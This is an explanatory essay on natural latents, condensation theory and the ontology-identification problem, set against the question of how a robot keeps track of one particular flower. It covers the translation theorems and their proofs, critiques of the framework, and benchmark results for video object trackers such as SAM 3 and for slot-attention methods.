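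Suppose two cameras film a flower that is equally likely to be red or white. Each camera records the colour and whether there is glare on its own lens, which is a matter of chance. Only the colour passes both tests:

| Candidate for Λ | Mediator? | Redundant? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No, the readings share 1 bit | Yes |
| The colour | Yes | Yes |
| The colour and the glare on the left lens | Yes | No, the right camera misses 1 bit |

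An exact natural latent exists only if some feature of one observation always equals some feature of the other, and nothing else connects them. This is rare, so Wentworth and Lorell allow small errors, which they measure in bits. In the example of the bag with two coins, the coin's identity makes two flips independent, but a single flip leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about which coin it is. If each observation is a batch of ten flips, this error falls to about 0.003 bits, and the coin's identity is very nearly a natural latent.

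### Why the other agent must have it too

The main theorem is that a mediator determines anything redundant. Let the redundant variable be the flower's colour, and let M be any mediator, perhaps one that another agent uses. Suppose someone who knows M gives red a probability of p. Each camera reveals the colour, so each must show red with probability p. The two readings are independent given M, so the left camera shows red and the right one white with probability p(1 − p). But the cameras never disagree, so p(1 − p) must be zero, which means that p is either 0 or 1 and M determines the colour.

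When the conditions hold only approximately, the errors add. If the observations share ε₁ bits of mutual information given M, and each observation leaves at most ε₂ bits of uncertainty about the redundant variable, then M leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about that variable.

Wentworth and Lorell work this out for Carol, who flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes the median, which is the side that came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so ε₁ is zero. The medians nearly always agree unless the coin is close to fair, and someone who has seen only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average about the first median. Most of this uncertainty comes from biases within about 0.03 of one half, which have about 6% of the prior probability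 and make the median almost equally likely to be heads or tails. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first median.

This bound is conservative. The first batch determines its own median exactly, so one of the two redundancy errors is zero, and counting the errors separately halves the bound to 0.058. The true figure is about 0.04. Batch size matters much more. With three flips in each batch, the redundancy error would be 0.77 bits out of a possible 1, and the guarantee would be nearly useless.

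Suppose the robot and its owner give the same probabilities to two observations, and each uses a latent variable as a mediator to explain the connection between the observations. According to the translation theorem, the owner's latent variable is guaranteed to be a function of the robot's, whatever mediator the robot uses, if and only if the owner's latent variable is natural.

The "if" direction holds because the robot's mediator determines any redundant variable. For the "only if" direction, the robot might use X₁ as its latent variable. X₁ is a mediator because someone who already knows X₁ can't learn anything more about it from X₂. The owner's variable must then be a function of X₁. The robot might also have used X₂, so the owner's variable must be a function of X₂ as well, which makes it redundant.

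If both agents use natural latents, each agent's variable determines the other's. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* gives the corresponding results for approximate cases. A natural latent is both the smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable, and it is unique up to relabelling. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that these properties are why different minds might settle on natural latents. An agent with little memory benefits from the smallest summary that still predicts one part of the world from another, and an agent with unreliable sensors benefits from variables that it can recover from any of them. This intuition has not yet been turned into a theorem about what agents learn. The translation theorem guarantees only that a dictionary exists, so the agents still have to find out which words go with which variables.

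The theorem divides the ghost problem into claims that can be translated and claims that can't. Suppose the owner believes that a ghost causes both the cold spots on the stairs and the creaking in the attic, and that either is a sure sign of its presence. The robot predicts the same cold spots and creaks, but explains them by a draught. "The ghost is here" is then a natural latent, and it translates as "there is a draught". The owner may well deny that this is what they meant, which is a reason to consult their preferences, as Demski proposed. The ghost's mood has no translation, because no observation reveals it. The same is true of the name on the spacecraft. Natural latents cover things that leave traces in more than one place, but people also care about other things.

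### One definition for individuals and kinds

Suppose all the plants in a flower bed are of one variety, out of two possible varieties. Each plant also has its own pattern of veins and tears, worth 20 bits, and each photograph shows that morning's dew. Monday's and Friday's photographs of one plant share 21 bits, 1 for the variety and 20 for the pattern. Photographs of two different plants share only the 1 bit for the variety. The shared information is a natural latent in both cases. The 21 bits identify an individual, because they distinguish this plant from its neighbours, while the 1 bit identifies a kind.

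Wentworth and Lorell generalize the individual case to any system in which part of the state lasts over some period while the rest gets scrambled. The lasting part is approximately a natural latent between the system's states at the beginning and end of that period. This part is the average energy in an isolated gas, and the arrangement of the veins in the flower, where the dew gets scrambled.

Learning what a kind of object is generally like takes many examples, because a single one may be unusual, such as a dog with three legs. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* therefore compares large random groups of dogs. Each group of a thousand or more gives nearly the same estimate of the general properties, and once these are known, one group reveals almost nothing more about another.

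The definition is strict about how well a structure must last. In the row of cells from the boundary proposal, a moving block had ten hidden bits, each with a 10% chance of flipping at every step. If Λ includes the ten bits as they are now, the block's next state leaves 4.7 bits of uncertainty about them. If Λ leaves them out, the two states still share 5.3 bits that Λ doesn't explain. Λ isn't close to natural in either case. A flower comes closer because many cells record the course of each vein, so the course can still be recovered after a few cells change.

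To compare Monday's flower with Friday's, somebody must already have found the flower in both pictures. A reader of *Natural Latents: The Concepts* raised the same worry about dogs, asking how anyone can learn what dogs share without first knowing which things are dogs. The reply compared the two tasks to a pair of equations. "x = 2y" and "y = x/2" are the same equation, so they don't determine x or y. "x = 2y" and "y = x − 3" also define each variable in terms of the other, but they have a single solution, x = 6 and y = 3. Clustering algorithms work like the second pair, finding the groups and their properties together. The robot could likewise compare Monday's flower with each of Friday's. The right one would match on all 20 bits of the pattern, and a wrong one would do so about once in a million. This works well for flowers but not for exact duplicates, and the reader pointed out that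 somebody still has to choose which features to compare.

Another difficulty is that nobody can recognise a dog from one of its atoms, so "dog" is not redundant across the atoms. A weaker condition requires only that we can recover the variable when any one part is missing, but people can recognise a dog with far more than one atom missing. Wentworth considered requiring that most random samples of 2% of the atoms be enough to recognise the dog. The simple version fails because someone can encode information so that any 2% of the parts reveal it while a single part reveals nothing. He called the problem an active topic of research.

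It is also unclear when natural latents of different objects are the same property. Redness may be a natural latent over the parts of a marker and over the parts of a car, but that doesn't make it one property. This puzzle motivated *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution*, which proves a theorem about mixtures of several probability distributions. If a variable remains natural over the mixture when the proportions change, it is also natural over each distribution separately. The post leaves the application to redness for later.

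### The theorem that failed and came back

Wentworth and Lorell had also used a looser definition, which doesn't require an observation to determine the latent variable exactly. A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) gave the example of a bathroom where the temperature affects whether the mirror fogs and whether a person has goose pimples. If you know the temperature, seeing one sign doesn't help you predict the other. Once you have seen the mirror, you learn almost nothing more about the temperature from the goose pimples. But you still don't know the exact temperature, so the temperature is a "stochastic" natural latent rather than a "deterministic" one.

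In this example, a coarser variable does satisfy the strict definition: whether the temperature is in the range where the mirror fogs. This works only if the goose pimples change at about the same temperature. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that such a replacement always exists, with errors not much larger than the original's. A proof would be useful because stochastic latents are easier to find in data. Researchers can look for three variables, each of which makes the other two independent.

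Wentworth and Lorell offered a $500 bounty in April 2025, and in August they published their own proof, in which the errors grew by at most a factor of about nine. The proof's first step replaced the latent variable with a random one, drawn using only one of the two observations. They thought they had already shown that this step couldn't make the errors much worse.

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood had planned to try for the bounty but decided to study the proof instead. After about 20 hours, they found that the step was invalid. With Lorell's help, they strengthened their counterexamples until the error grew without limit. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) then proved the step for a different measure of error, but the conjecture remained open.

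Gillen and Harwood still thought the conjecture was true. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), they searched for cases where the best deterministic latent does much worse than the best stochastic one. The largest ratio they found was about 1.82, for a pair of yes-or-no variables. They had nearly proved the conjecture for two such variables when each is equally likely to be yes or no, but had no promising approach to the general case. They suggested that an automated prover might settle it within a year or two.

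Seven months later, in August 2026, Lorell published a proof that he had produced in about a month with the help of large language models. He wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It shows that for any two observations with finitely many possible values, the total error of the best deterministic latent is at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic one. The proof also works for a version of the conjecture that another researcher had already written independently in Lean. Contributors using AI models have since reduced the constant to 698 and then to 96, and one has shown that it can't be lower than 1.948.

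The size of the constant determines whether the theorem is useful in practice. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.001 bits and the constant is 1,771, the error of the deterministic replacement could be as high as about 1.8 bits, which is more information than a yes-or-no variable can hold. A constant of 96 limits the error to about 0.1 bits.

The theorem limits only the sum of the errors. It would be false if it also required the replacement to explain the connection between the observations at least as well as the original does. For example, two sensors that each report one bit and agree 90% of the time share 0.53 bits. A latent variable that copies the first sensor a random 1% of the time, and is otherwise blank, explains 1% of the shared information with a redundancy error of 0.0047 bits. A deterministic latent can't copy a sensor only some of the time, so to explain that much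 it needs an error of at least 0.47 bits, a hundred times larger.

The failed proof didn't affect the translation theorem. According to *Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms*, an older version of the main theorem was about stochastic latents, while the 2025 paper states it for deterministic ones.

### Almost the same predictions

The translation theorem tolerates small errors in the latent variables, but it assumes that the agents' predictions are identical. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that nearly identical predictions may not be enough. In its example, two agents consider a channel that carries a million-bit message. One is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that the output is random noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰. The whole message is very nearly a natural latent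 between input and output for the first agent, while the second agent's natural latent is empty. About 50 bits of evidence would convert either agent to the other's view, but their latent variables differ by a million bits.

The same thing can happen with an individual plant. Suppose someone photographs a pot on the terrace twice, a week apart. The owner is 99% sure that it held the same plant both times, while the robot is 99% sure that a gardener swapped the plant for another of the same variety. Less than 7 bits of evidence would bring either to even odds. But for the owner, "what the two pictures share" includes the plant's own 20-bit pattern, while for the robot it includes only the variety.

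Some readers didn't see this as a fault, because a little evidence should sometimes change a concept completely. A short scientific paper, for example, can overturn a theory along with the concepts that researchers use. One reader added that a sensible agent would keep the two hypotheses separate, each with its own latent variables, instead of deriving one set from the average. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* discusses several repairs, including using a different measure of the distance between two sets of predictions and choosing natural latents that are more robust to new evidence. Such latents exist in the channel example. They still differ by about a million bits in how much they reveal about the message, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies.

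*Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* calls the problem the main remaining loophole, and notes that the agents could in principle close it by experiment, since they expect different results. For the pot, comparing the two photographs would be enough. Experiments help less when they come too late. A person and an AI might agree about every ordinary day in a vault but disagree about what a robbery would look like. They would discover the difference only during a robbery.

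### Who divides up the observations?

The agents must also agree on what counts as X₁ and X₂. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed Wentworth's work on abstraction in 2023, and one of their main criticisms was that it depends on such choices.

Two agents could agree on every prediction and still disagree about whether there is a height to talk about, because they describe the data with different variables. Suppose two cameras measure a flower's height, which has a variance of 100, and each adds its own error with a variance of 1, all Gaussian. The two measurements share about 2.8 bits, so any mediator must carry at least that much information, and the height does. A second agent could describe the same data by the sum of the measurements and their difference. The covariance of the sum and the difference equals the variance of the first measurement minus that of the second, which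 is zero. Since the variables are Gaussian, the sum and the difference are therefore independent, and the natural latent between them is empty.

Wentworth replied that physics strongly favours some divisions over others. Causes act locally, so patches of space and time are natural units, and no sensible agent would combine the states of five distant patches into one variable. Each agent can describe a single patch however it likes without affecting the result. One of the critics objected that physicists often describe many particles by their centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, which is reasonable even though it combines all of them. Wentworth's answer seems good enough for two photographs taken on different days, which nobody is likely to add and subtract. It is less helpful inside one photograph, where the robot has to decide which pixels belong together.

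### Having the information without having the concept

Chan, Lang and Jenner also objected that the theorems applied only in infinite limits, while real abstractions involve finite systems. Wentworth agreed, and the 2025 theorem addresses the objection because it needs only two observations and gives explicit error bounds. The critics asked for more precision too, but Wentworth defended his rough proofs, arguing that formal detail is wasted until the right definitions are known. The failure of the 2025 proof supports the critics on this point, although the version in Lean is now fully precise.

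Their objection about representation still stands. The translation theorem guarantees that the owner's variable is a function of the robot's, but it doesn't limit how complicated that function is. A robot whose only latent variable was a stored copy of the left camera's picture would satisfy the theorem. The owner's flower would be a function of that picture, but to compute the function the robot would have to solve the whole problem of vision. Wentworth said in 2023 that he agreed entirely with this criticism and was working on it. The 2025 theorems still concern how much information a variable contains, not how an agent encodes it.

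The critics also wanted experiments, since whether different minds use the same abstractions is mostly an empirical question. Wentworth answered that he had run some simple checks on networks trained to read handwritten digits, and that it was hard to know what to measure before the theory was settled. Wentworth and Lorell cite other researchers' evidence that networks converge, but report no experiments of their own on trained networks.

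Even where natural latents exist, an agent may not learn them. A reader of *Natural Latents: The Concepts* observed that any collection of dogs contains a vast number of smaller collections, such as the grey dogs with three legs, each with its own natural latent. No agent could learn them all, and the theory doesn't predict which ones an agent will learn. A reviewer of the 2023 critique thought the theory needed results about learning, including how much data and computing power an agent needs to learn a given abstraction.

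A natural latent can also combine things that people keep apart. If Monday's and Friday's photographs both show the flower's veins and a scratch on the lens, the natural latent between them contains both, and the definition doesn't separate the flower from the scratch. Another reader saw the same danger for human values. An AI might have one variable for what is good and another for what only looks good, and a natural latent that combines them doesn't show which one to aim for.

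## How are concepts inside other concepts handled?

A natural latent puts everything that its observations share into one variable. This is too coarse when all the observations share some information and only a few share the rest. Suppose the robot has three close-up photographs. Photographs 1 and 2 each show a different petal of the owner's flower, and photograph 3 shows a petal of a neighbouring flower of the same variety. All three reveal the variety, which is 1 bit. The first two also share 4 bits about the character of the owner's flower, such as its shade and health, and each has 3 bits about its own petal. Photograph 3 has 7 bits of its own, 4 for the neighbour's character and 3 for its petal.

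No variable is natural over all three photographs. If a variable contains only the variety, photographs 1 and 2 still share 4 bits that it doesn't explain. If it also contains the flower's character, nobody can recover the variable from photograph 3.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation instead uses several latent variables, each labeled with the set of observations it contributes to (*Concepts, information, and objectivity*, 2026). The variety gets the label {1, 2, 3}, the flower's character gets {1, 2}, and whatever remains in each photograph gets its own label.

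### The cost of a question

Abram Demski's review, *Condensation* (2025), compares the theory to running an information desk. Clerks keep the answers in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The clerks aim only to minimize the amount of text fetched. A notebook on differential equations might carry the tags for both fluid mechanics and population dynamics, so that a clerk answering questions about both fetches the shared mathematics only once.

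In the version with probabilities, the observations are the questions and the latent variables are the notebooks. A model may have one latent variable Λ_A for every set A of observations, though most are usually empty. The variables that contribute to an observation must together determine it. For any set B of observations, the simple score is

S(B) = the sum of H(Λ_A) over every A that overlaps B

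This can't be less than H(X_B), the entropy of the observations in B, because the variables being counted determine those observations. A good model comes close to that minimum for every B. Here are the costs, in bits, for four ways of organising the photographs:

| Photographs asked about | Minimum | Everything in one variable | Variety and flower in one shared variable | Only the variety shared | Three levels |
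|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 18 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 18 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 and 2 | 11 | 18 | 11 | 15 | 11 |
| 1 and 3 | 15 | 18 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| All three | 18 | 18 | 18 | 22 | 18 |

Only the model with three levels uses the minimum number of bits for every subset of the photographs. A shared variable that includes the flower's character wastes 4 bits when someone asks about photograph 3 alone. If the shared variable leaves the character out, photographs 1 and 2 must each store a copy, and the total for both counts it twice. Three of the four models look equally good when judged only by the total for all three photographs, which is why the theory scores every subset.

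Giving the right variable the wrong label also requires extra bits. *Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives an example with three words that are either all animals or all tools, with two possible words for each topic. If the topic is labeled {2, 3}, word 1 needs its own copy of the topic, so answering a question about words 1 and 2 takes 4 bits instead of 3.

Eisenstat's main measure, the conditioned score, accounts for the fact that a clerk who fetches a specialised notebook has always fetched the more general ones too. It replaces H(Λ_A) with the entropy left in Λ_A once we know every variable whose label strictly contains A. Suppose the flower is equally likely to be red or white, and the variety predicts its colour correctly 90% of the time. Recording the colour takes 1 bit on its own, but only 0.47 bits once the variety is known.

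*Relating almost perfect condensation conditions*, a follow-up from the Iliad fellowship, shows that any excess over the minimum has exactly two sources. One is dependence between the latent variables that the hierarchy of labels doesn't account for. The other is uncertainty about the latent variables that remains after seeing the observations in question. Each of the two flawed ways of sharing a variable in the table involves only one of these sources. The duplicated character adds 4 bits of unexplained dependence, and the character that can't be determined from photograph 3 adds 4 bits of uncertainty.

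Demski has doubts about the information desk. The theory penalizes fetching text but not storing it or thinking about it. It also assumes that visitors ask several questions at once and that clerks fetch every notebook with a matching tag, which he finds hard to justify except by the results these assumptions give. If visitors asked one question at a time, the best arrangement would be a separate notebook for each answer, with no shared concepts. He suggests that penalizing storage would bring the shared notebooks back, since separate answers repeat so much. Saving storage seems a more realistic reason for an agent with limited memory to form concepts, but the theorems don't yet cover it.

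### Thirty-six points

An example from March 2026 applies the score to 36 points on a plane. The points form two pairs of clusters, and the clusters in each pair are fairly close together. In each draw of the data, the four clusters are either all round or all stretched along the same diagonal. The positions and the shape vary between draws, but each point always belongs to the same cluster.

An autoregressive model, the type behind most language models, generates the points one at a time, each based on all the earlier ones. The randomness used for the first point therefore affects all 36. A question about the first point involves only that point's randomness, but a question about the last point alone involves as much randomness as a question about the whole set.

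Many image generators instead draw one random vector and turn it into all the points at once. Since the vector contributes to every point, answering any question takes the same amount of work, and the score is good only for questions about nearly all the points. The score penalises these generators for how they arrange the information, even though both kinds of model could predict the data well.

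The model that does well has a variable for the shape that contributes to all 36 points. It also has a variable for the centre of each group, a variable for the centre of each cluster, and some noise for each point. A question about one cluster doesn't involve the centres of the others. The score is still not perfect, because a few points don't determine the parameters exactly. A single point, for example, gives very little information about the shape. If the three shapes are equally likely, this alone adds nearly 1.6 bits to the penalty for asking about one point, whereas a question about all 36 leaves hardly any doubt about the shape.

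### What two good models must share

Eisenstat calls a model a perfect condensation if it reaches the minimum conditioned score for every subset. He proved that a model does this exactly when two conditions hold. First, each observation on its own determines every latent variable that contributes to it. Second, once we know the variables whose labels strictly contain a given variable's label, that variable is independent of all those whose labels neither contain its label nor lie inside it.

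Some data have no perfect condensation. One example is a staircase lamp with two switches, each equally likely to be up or down, where the lamp is on when the switches differ. Any two of the three observations are independent, so they share no information to put in a common variable, yet any two determine the third. If each observation has its own variable, a question about all three requires 3 bits instead of 2. If one 2-bit variable contributes to all three, a question about the lamp alone requires 2 bits instead of 1. Demski points out that in cases like this even an approximately perfect condensation may not exist.

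When two agents both have perfect condensations of the same observations, their concepts must match in a particular sense. Take any label, such as {1, 2}, and bundle the variable with that label together with every variable whose label contains it. Each agent's bundle is then a function of the other's. The individual variables need not match. The robot might record the flower's colour under {1, 2}, while the owner records whether the colour is the usual one for the variety. Neither record determines the other, but anyone who also knows the variety can convert between them. (The simple score would prefer the owner's version, because it is independent of the variety and costs 0.47 bits by itself.)

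The guarantee is weaker for imperfect condensations. Some of the information in one agent's variable may be in neighbouring variables in the other agent's model, so recovering it may take a somewhat larger bundle. Eisenstat's theorem bounds the remaining uncertainty. The bound grows as variables become harder to recover from observations and as the hierarchy leaves more dependence unexplained.

Requiring every observation to reveal the whole concept is too strict for a camera, since one pixel never reveals a flower. In later work, Eisenstat requires only that any large enough part of a variable's observations be sufficient to recover it. If the labels also differ from one another by enough observations, he expects the variables of two such models to pair off one to one. If the labels don't differ by that much, each variable in one model should still be determined by a small number of variables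 in the other. The Iliad follow-up found that a low conditioned score guarantees the recovery and independence this definition requires, but the converse requires a stronger recovery condition.

The requirement that labels be well separated causes trouble when one concept is inside another. Eisenstat's example is a tree and one of its branches. To keep the two variables apart, we should be able to work out the tree's overall shape with the branch hidden, which is reasonable if the branch is small. But if a flower has five equal petals, hiding one removes a fifth of the flower, and we may not be able to recover its overall shape without facts about that petal. A flower and its petals are probably too close in size for the theorem to separate them cleanly.

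Counting pixels is also a poor measure of evidence, because a hundred neighbouring pixels give less information about a shape than a hundred scattered ones. Eisenstat suggests a version that requires the observations to be spread out, but suspects that the colours in many visual scenes won't satisfy that either. One of his test cases is a random walk, a position that moves up or down by chance at each step. Two agents could summarise the walk by recording the position at different moments. He expects that a few of one agent's records would nearly determine each of the other's, but that single records wouldn't match one to one. Agents looking at a natural scene may not be able to get a closer correspondence than this.

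None of this has much experimental support yet. Kirchner calculated the score for features taken from small language models, but didn't test whether two models with good scores agree on their concepts.

### Natural latents inside a condensation

Condensation includes natural latents as a special case. We can turn a natural latent for some observations into a condensation by giving the latent the label that covers all of them and storing each observation under its own label. If the two natural latent conditions each hold with an error of at most ε, the score is within 2ε of the minimum for every subset. Eisenstat's theorem, applied to these condensations, recovers the result that two natural latents over the same observations determine each other.

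Conversely, one condensation contains many natural latents. Given all the variables that contribute to at least two observations in a set, the observations are approximately independent, and we can approximately recover those variables with any one observation missing. For the three photographs, these variables are the variety and the flower's character. We can recover both from any two photographs but not from photograph 3 alone, so together they are a natural latent only in the weak sense.

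A set of observations has a natural latent in the full sense only if it has no structure at a lower level, meaning that anything shared by two of the observations is shared by all of them. Photographs 1 and 2 qualify, and their natural latent is the 5 bits of variety and character. Photographs 1 and 3 also qualify, and their natural latent is the 1 bit of variety. A condensation thus shows how the facts about an individual and the facts about its kind fit together, which a list of separate natural latents would not.

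### Which pixels belong to the flower?

The photographs were already divided into three observations, each showing one petal. Wentworth and Lorell likewise assume that two agents can agree on a way to divide their data. Demski warns that dividing the data already imposes a set of concepts, and reports that Eisenstat avoided the name "observable variables" for this reason.

Given the division, condensation can match sightings to individuals. Suppose the robot wrongly decides that photographs 1 and 3 show the same flower, and labels the character of the owner's flower {1, 3}. Photograph 2 then needs its own copy, so a question about photographs 1 and 2 takes 15 bits instead of 11, and a question about photograph 3 takes 12 instead of 8. Because the correct label takes fewer bits, condensation selects it without anyone telling the robot which photographs go together.

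Nested concepts are harder to handle with raw pixels, because a label is a fixed set of observations and the flower is not always in the same pixels. If the flower might appear anywhere in a frame of 100 by 100 pixels, its variable contributes to all 10,000, even if the flower covers only 200 at a time. Answering a question about a pixel in the corner then requires accounting for the flower's veins. Eisenstat's objection to Markov blankets, in which a snail might crawl to either of two patches of ground, was based on the same difficulty.

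Kirchner's results depended heavily on alignment, meaning whether related words fell at the same positions in each text. The observations were positions in a text, counted in tokens (words or parts of words). In the openings of children's stories, where "once upon a time" always starts at the first word, features from a sparse autoencoder (a tool that splits a network's internal activity into many parts, few of them active at once) scored better than random ones. In stretches of web text that started at random places, related words surely occurred too, but not at fixed positions, and every method came within about 0.1 bits of storing each token separately.

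A program-based version of the theory avoids fixed labels. It measures the length of the text needed to describe a single dataset, so the label can be whichever pixels the object covers in that data. Jeremy Gillen's *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* gives the example of two red squares on a black background. Ideally, the description has one string for the concept of a red square, one for each square, one for the background colour, and a main program that combines them. Describing all the pixels of one square takes the main program, the concept string and that square's string, and these together are close to the shortest possible description.

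In a later version, the program also prints a list of which observations each string contributes to. This list is the closest condensation comes to answering the robot's question. For a film of the garden, it would show which pixels in Monday's and Friday's frames belong to the same flower, because storing the flower's veins once takes less space than storing them twice.

The theory scores descriptions but doesn't say how to find a good one, and the number of possible labels roughly doubles with every extra pixel. The shortest description also can't distinguish a flower that persists from one that is replaced by an exact replica behind a leaf, since one string describes the veins of both the original and the replica. In Gillen's image the squares look alike, so an individual square's string can add only that square's location to the concept of a red square.

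## What do trained networks do when they track or name one object?

Condensation scores descriptions of a film but gives no method for finding a good one. Engineers have trained networks on large collections of video without a theory, and some of these networks now do much of what the garden robot's owner asked for on Monday.

### Carrying an outline forward

In the standard task, a user outlines an object in the first frame of a video, and a network must outline the same object in every later frame. Meta's Segment Anything systems do this with a small memory. According to *TinySAM 2* (2026), SAM 2's memory always keeps the frame with the user's outline, along with the six most recent frames and the outlines the network drew on them. The network compares each new frame with the stored ones and marks the pixels that match the stored object. It then stores the new frame and drops the oldest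 of the six.

The tracker that Carion and colleagues built for SAM 3 works in much the same way, but stores only frames in which it detects the object with high confidence, so frames where a leaf hides the flower don't fill the memory. For each frame, the tracker also draws three candidate outlines and keeps the one with the highest confidence score.

Researchers score these systems from 0 to 100 by how well the area and edge of each outline match the correct one. In DAVIS 2017, an older test, most objects are prominent and stand alone. *MOSEv2* (Ding, Ying and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test of 5,024 videos, chosen to include crowds of similar objects, objects that vanish and come back, fog, darkness and camouflage. SAM 2 scores 90.7 on DAVIS 2017 and 50.9 on MOSEv2, while SAM 3 scores 92.2 and 60.3.

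Reappearance is the worst of these difficulties. *VOS-Agent* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that won a 2026 contest on MOSEv2 with a score of 69.82, compared with 62.49 for SAM 3 alone. SAM 3 alone had a subscore of 78.93 for objects that disappear but only 25.31 for objects that reappear. The winning system raised the reappearance subscore only to 34.87.

Wu and colleagues added two components to SAM 3: a second tracker for tiny objects and a vision-language model for objects with lookalikes. The model describes the target's distinguishing features, such as a logo or the text on a shirt, and searches later frames for them. If its choice differs from SAM 3's, it compares both candidates with the original picture. This applies a descriptivist theory of reference, since the model identifies the target by its description. The method helps when one player in a crowd wears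 a number, but it would not help distinguish two snails with the same shell.

*SAM3Dual* (Kim, Kim and Lim, 2026) took third place by giving SAM 3 a second memory for older frames. The system still jumped to a lookalike when the stored appearance fitted both objects, and it often went wrong when the target reappeared in a very different place. Kim, Kim and Lim conclude that remembering how an object looked is different from keeping track of which object it is. The Bayesian calculation for the snails led to the same conclusion.

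The usual score can also hide mistakes about whether the object is there at all. When the target is out of sight, an empty outline gets full marks. Hong, Park and colleagues (2026), in *When Predicting Nothing Beats SAM 3*, show that the expected score is

τ × p₁ × s + (1 − τ) × p₀

where τ is the share of frames that show the target, p₁ is how often the network marks something in those frames, s is the quality of those outlines, and p₀ is how often it correctly marks nothing in the other frames. They made a test in which the target is visible about a fifth of the time. SAM 3's figures give 0.2 × 0.89 × 0.84 + 0.8 × 0.80, or about 0.79. A program that never marks anything gets 0.80. When Hong and colleagues instead scored each outline as a solid shape extending through the whole video, the empty program got 0 and SAM 3 got 56.0.

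A p₀ of 0.80 means that SAM 3 marked something in a fifth of the frames where the target was absent. Wentworth allowed his program to return an error once the flower had rotted away, but a robot using SAM 3 would sometimes keep reporting a flower after somebody had picked it.

### Changes of form

Trackers have a different problem when the object itself changes, as when a flower opens or drops a petal. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking and Understanding Object Transformations*, found that trackers tend to treat a transformed object as gone, for example when someone slices an apple. Their system, TubeletGraph, tracks every region of the video and adds a new region to the target if the region first appears close to the target and is similar enough in kind. The second condition is based on the assumption that a chrysalis can turn into a butterfly but not into a bird. Knowing an object's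 kind can therefore help a system follow that object, even though the kind alone can't distinguish it from others of the same kind.

*Taking Apart and Putting Together* (Gardenal, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who takes a coffee pot apart and reassembles it. Trackers like SAM 3 cannot revise the number of objects, so they may keep one label on two separate parts or lose some of the parts. *Tracking Objects Through Assembly and Decomposition* (2026) points out that systems designed to track everything in a scene make a related mistake by treating the pieces of a split object as new arrivals.

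Gardenal and colleagues' method, TIPO, must first distinguish a broken object from a partly hidden one. If a hand crosses a pen, the pen's outline splits into two pieces. TIPO picks a point in each piece and uses a segmentation network to find the object containing that point. The network returns the whole pen from either point if the pen is intact, but only the piece containing the point if the pen is broken. A vision-language model then checks the proposed change, and TIPO records in a graph which objects came from which.

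TIPO and TubeletGraph were tested on 50 videos containing 256 assemblies and disassemblies. A recorded change counted as correct only if it had the right objects before and after and the right time. With SAM 3 as the tracker, TIPO scored 42.5 out of 100 and TubeletGraph scored 3.3. TubeletGraph scored 12.5 with SAM 2.1, a weaker tracker, because it starts searching only when the tracker loses the object, and a better tracker seldom loses it.

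The outlines were much better than these figures suggest. SAM 3 alone scored 87.9 for the area it marked, and TIPO raised this to 91.4. A network can therefore mark most of the right pixels but still miscount the objects they show.

A record like TIPO's suits the fallen petal better than the smallest-summary boundary, which treats the flower as one object in two places. The graph would show one flower becoming a flower and a petal, though the owner would still have to say which of them is "my flower".

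These systems come closer to solving the flower problem than anything Wentworth's critics could have pointed to in 2020, but over much shorter periods. The MOSEv2 videos last about 26 seconds on average, and the videos of coffee pots and furniture about 45 seconds. If a tracker had a one-in-a-thousand chance each minute of switching to a neighbouring flower, the probability that it never switched during four days of continuous film would be about 0.3%. The stored first frame can return the tracker to the right flower, but only while that flower still looks more like its image in the frame than its neighbours do. The tracker's memory isn't designed to represent the hidden arrangement of veins that Wentworth's definition relies on.

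### Learning what an object is without labels

Carion and colleagues trained SAM 3 on outlines that people had drawn or that people and other AI models had checked, so the network learned from people what counts as one object. Slot attention is an attempt to learn this without such outlines.

A slot is a list of numbers that is meant to describe one object. The network starts with several slots, usually filled at random, and a picture divided into patches. *MetaSlot* (2025) describes the slots as competing for each patch. If a patch matches one slot with a score of 2 and another with a score of 0, the first gets e²/(e² + 1), or 88% of the patch, and the second gets 12%. The network then updates each slot using an average of the patches, weighted by the slot's share of each, and repeats the process. During training, the network has to reconstruct the picture, or features of it, from the slots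 alone. Researchers hope that the easiest way to do this is to give each object its own slot.

*Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) proved the first theorem on when this hope is justified. The theorem assumes that each object has its own group of latent variables. It also assumes compositionality, meaning that every pixel depends on at most one object, and irreducibility, meaning that no object splits into parts that need no information in common.

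For example, suppose a flower covers three patches with brightness a, b and a + b, where a and b are latent variables. Drawing the whole flower takes two numbers. However we divide the patches into two groups, drawing one group takes one number and drawing the other takes two. The total for the parts is three, more than for the whole, so the flower is irreducible. Without the third patch, the other two would take two numbers whether drawn together or separately, so Brady and colleagues would count them as two objects.

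A network with two slots, each with room for two numbers, can hold exactly the four numbers in a scene with two such flowers. If it divides either flower between the slots, it needs at least five numbers, so it can't reproduce the picture. It could avoid this by letting both slots affect the same patch, but the theorem requires the network's own way of drawing pictures to be compositional too. Each slot must therefore hold one flower. By the theorem, any network that can reproduce every scene in this way has slots that match the true objects one to one, though each slot may describe its object in different terms.

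Unlike independent component analysis, this argument doesn't require the latent variables to be independent. For example, two flowers can wilt together in a drought and still get separate slots.

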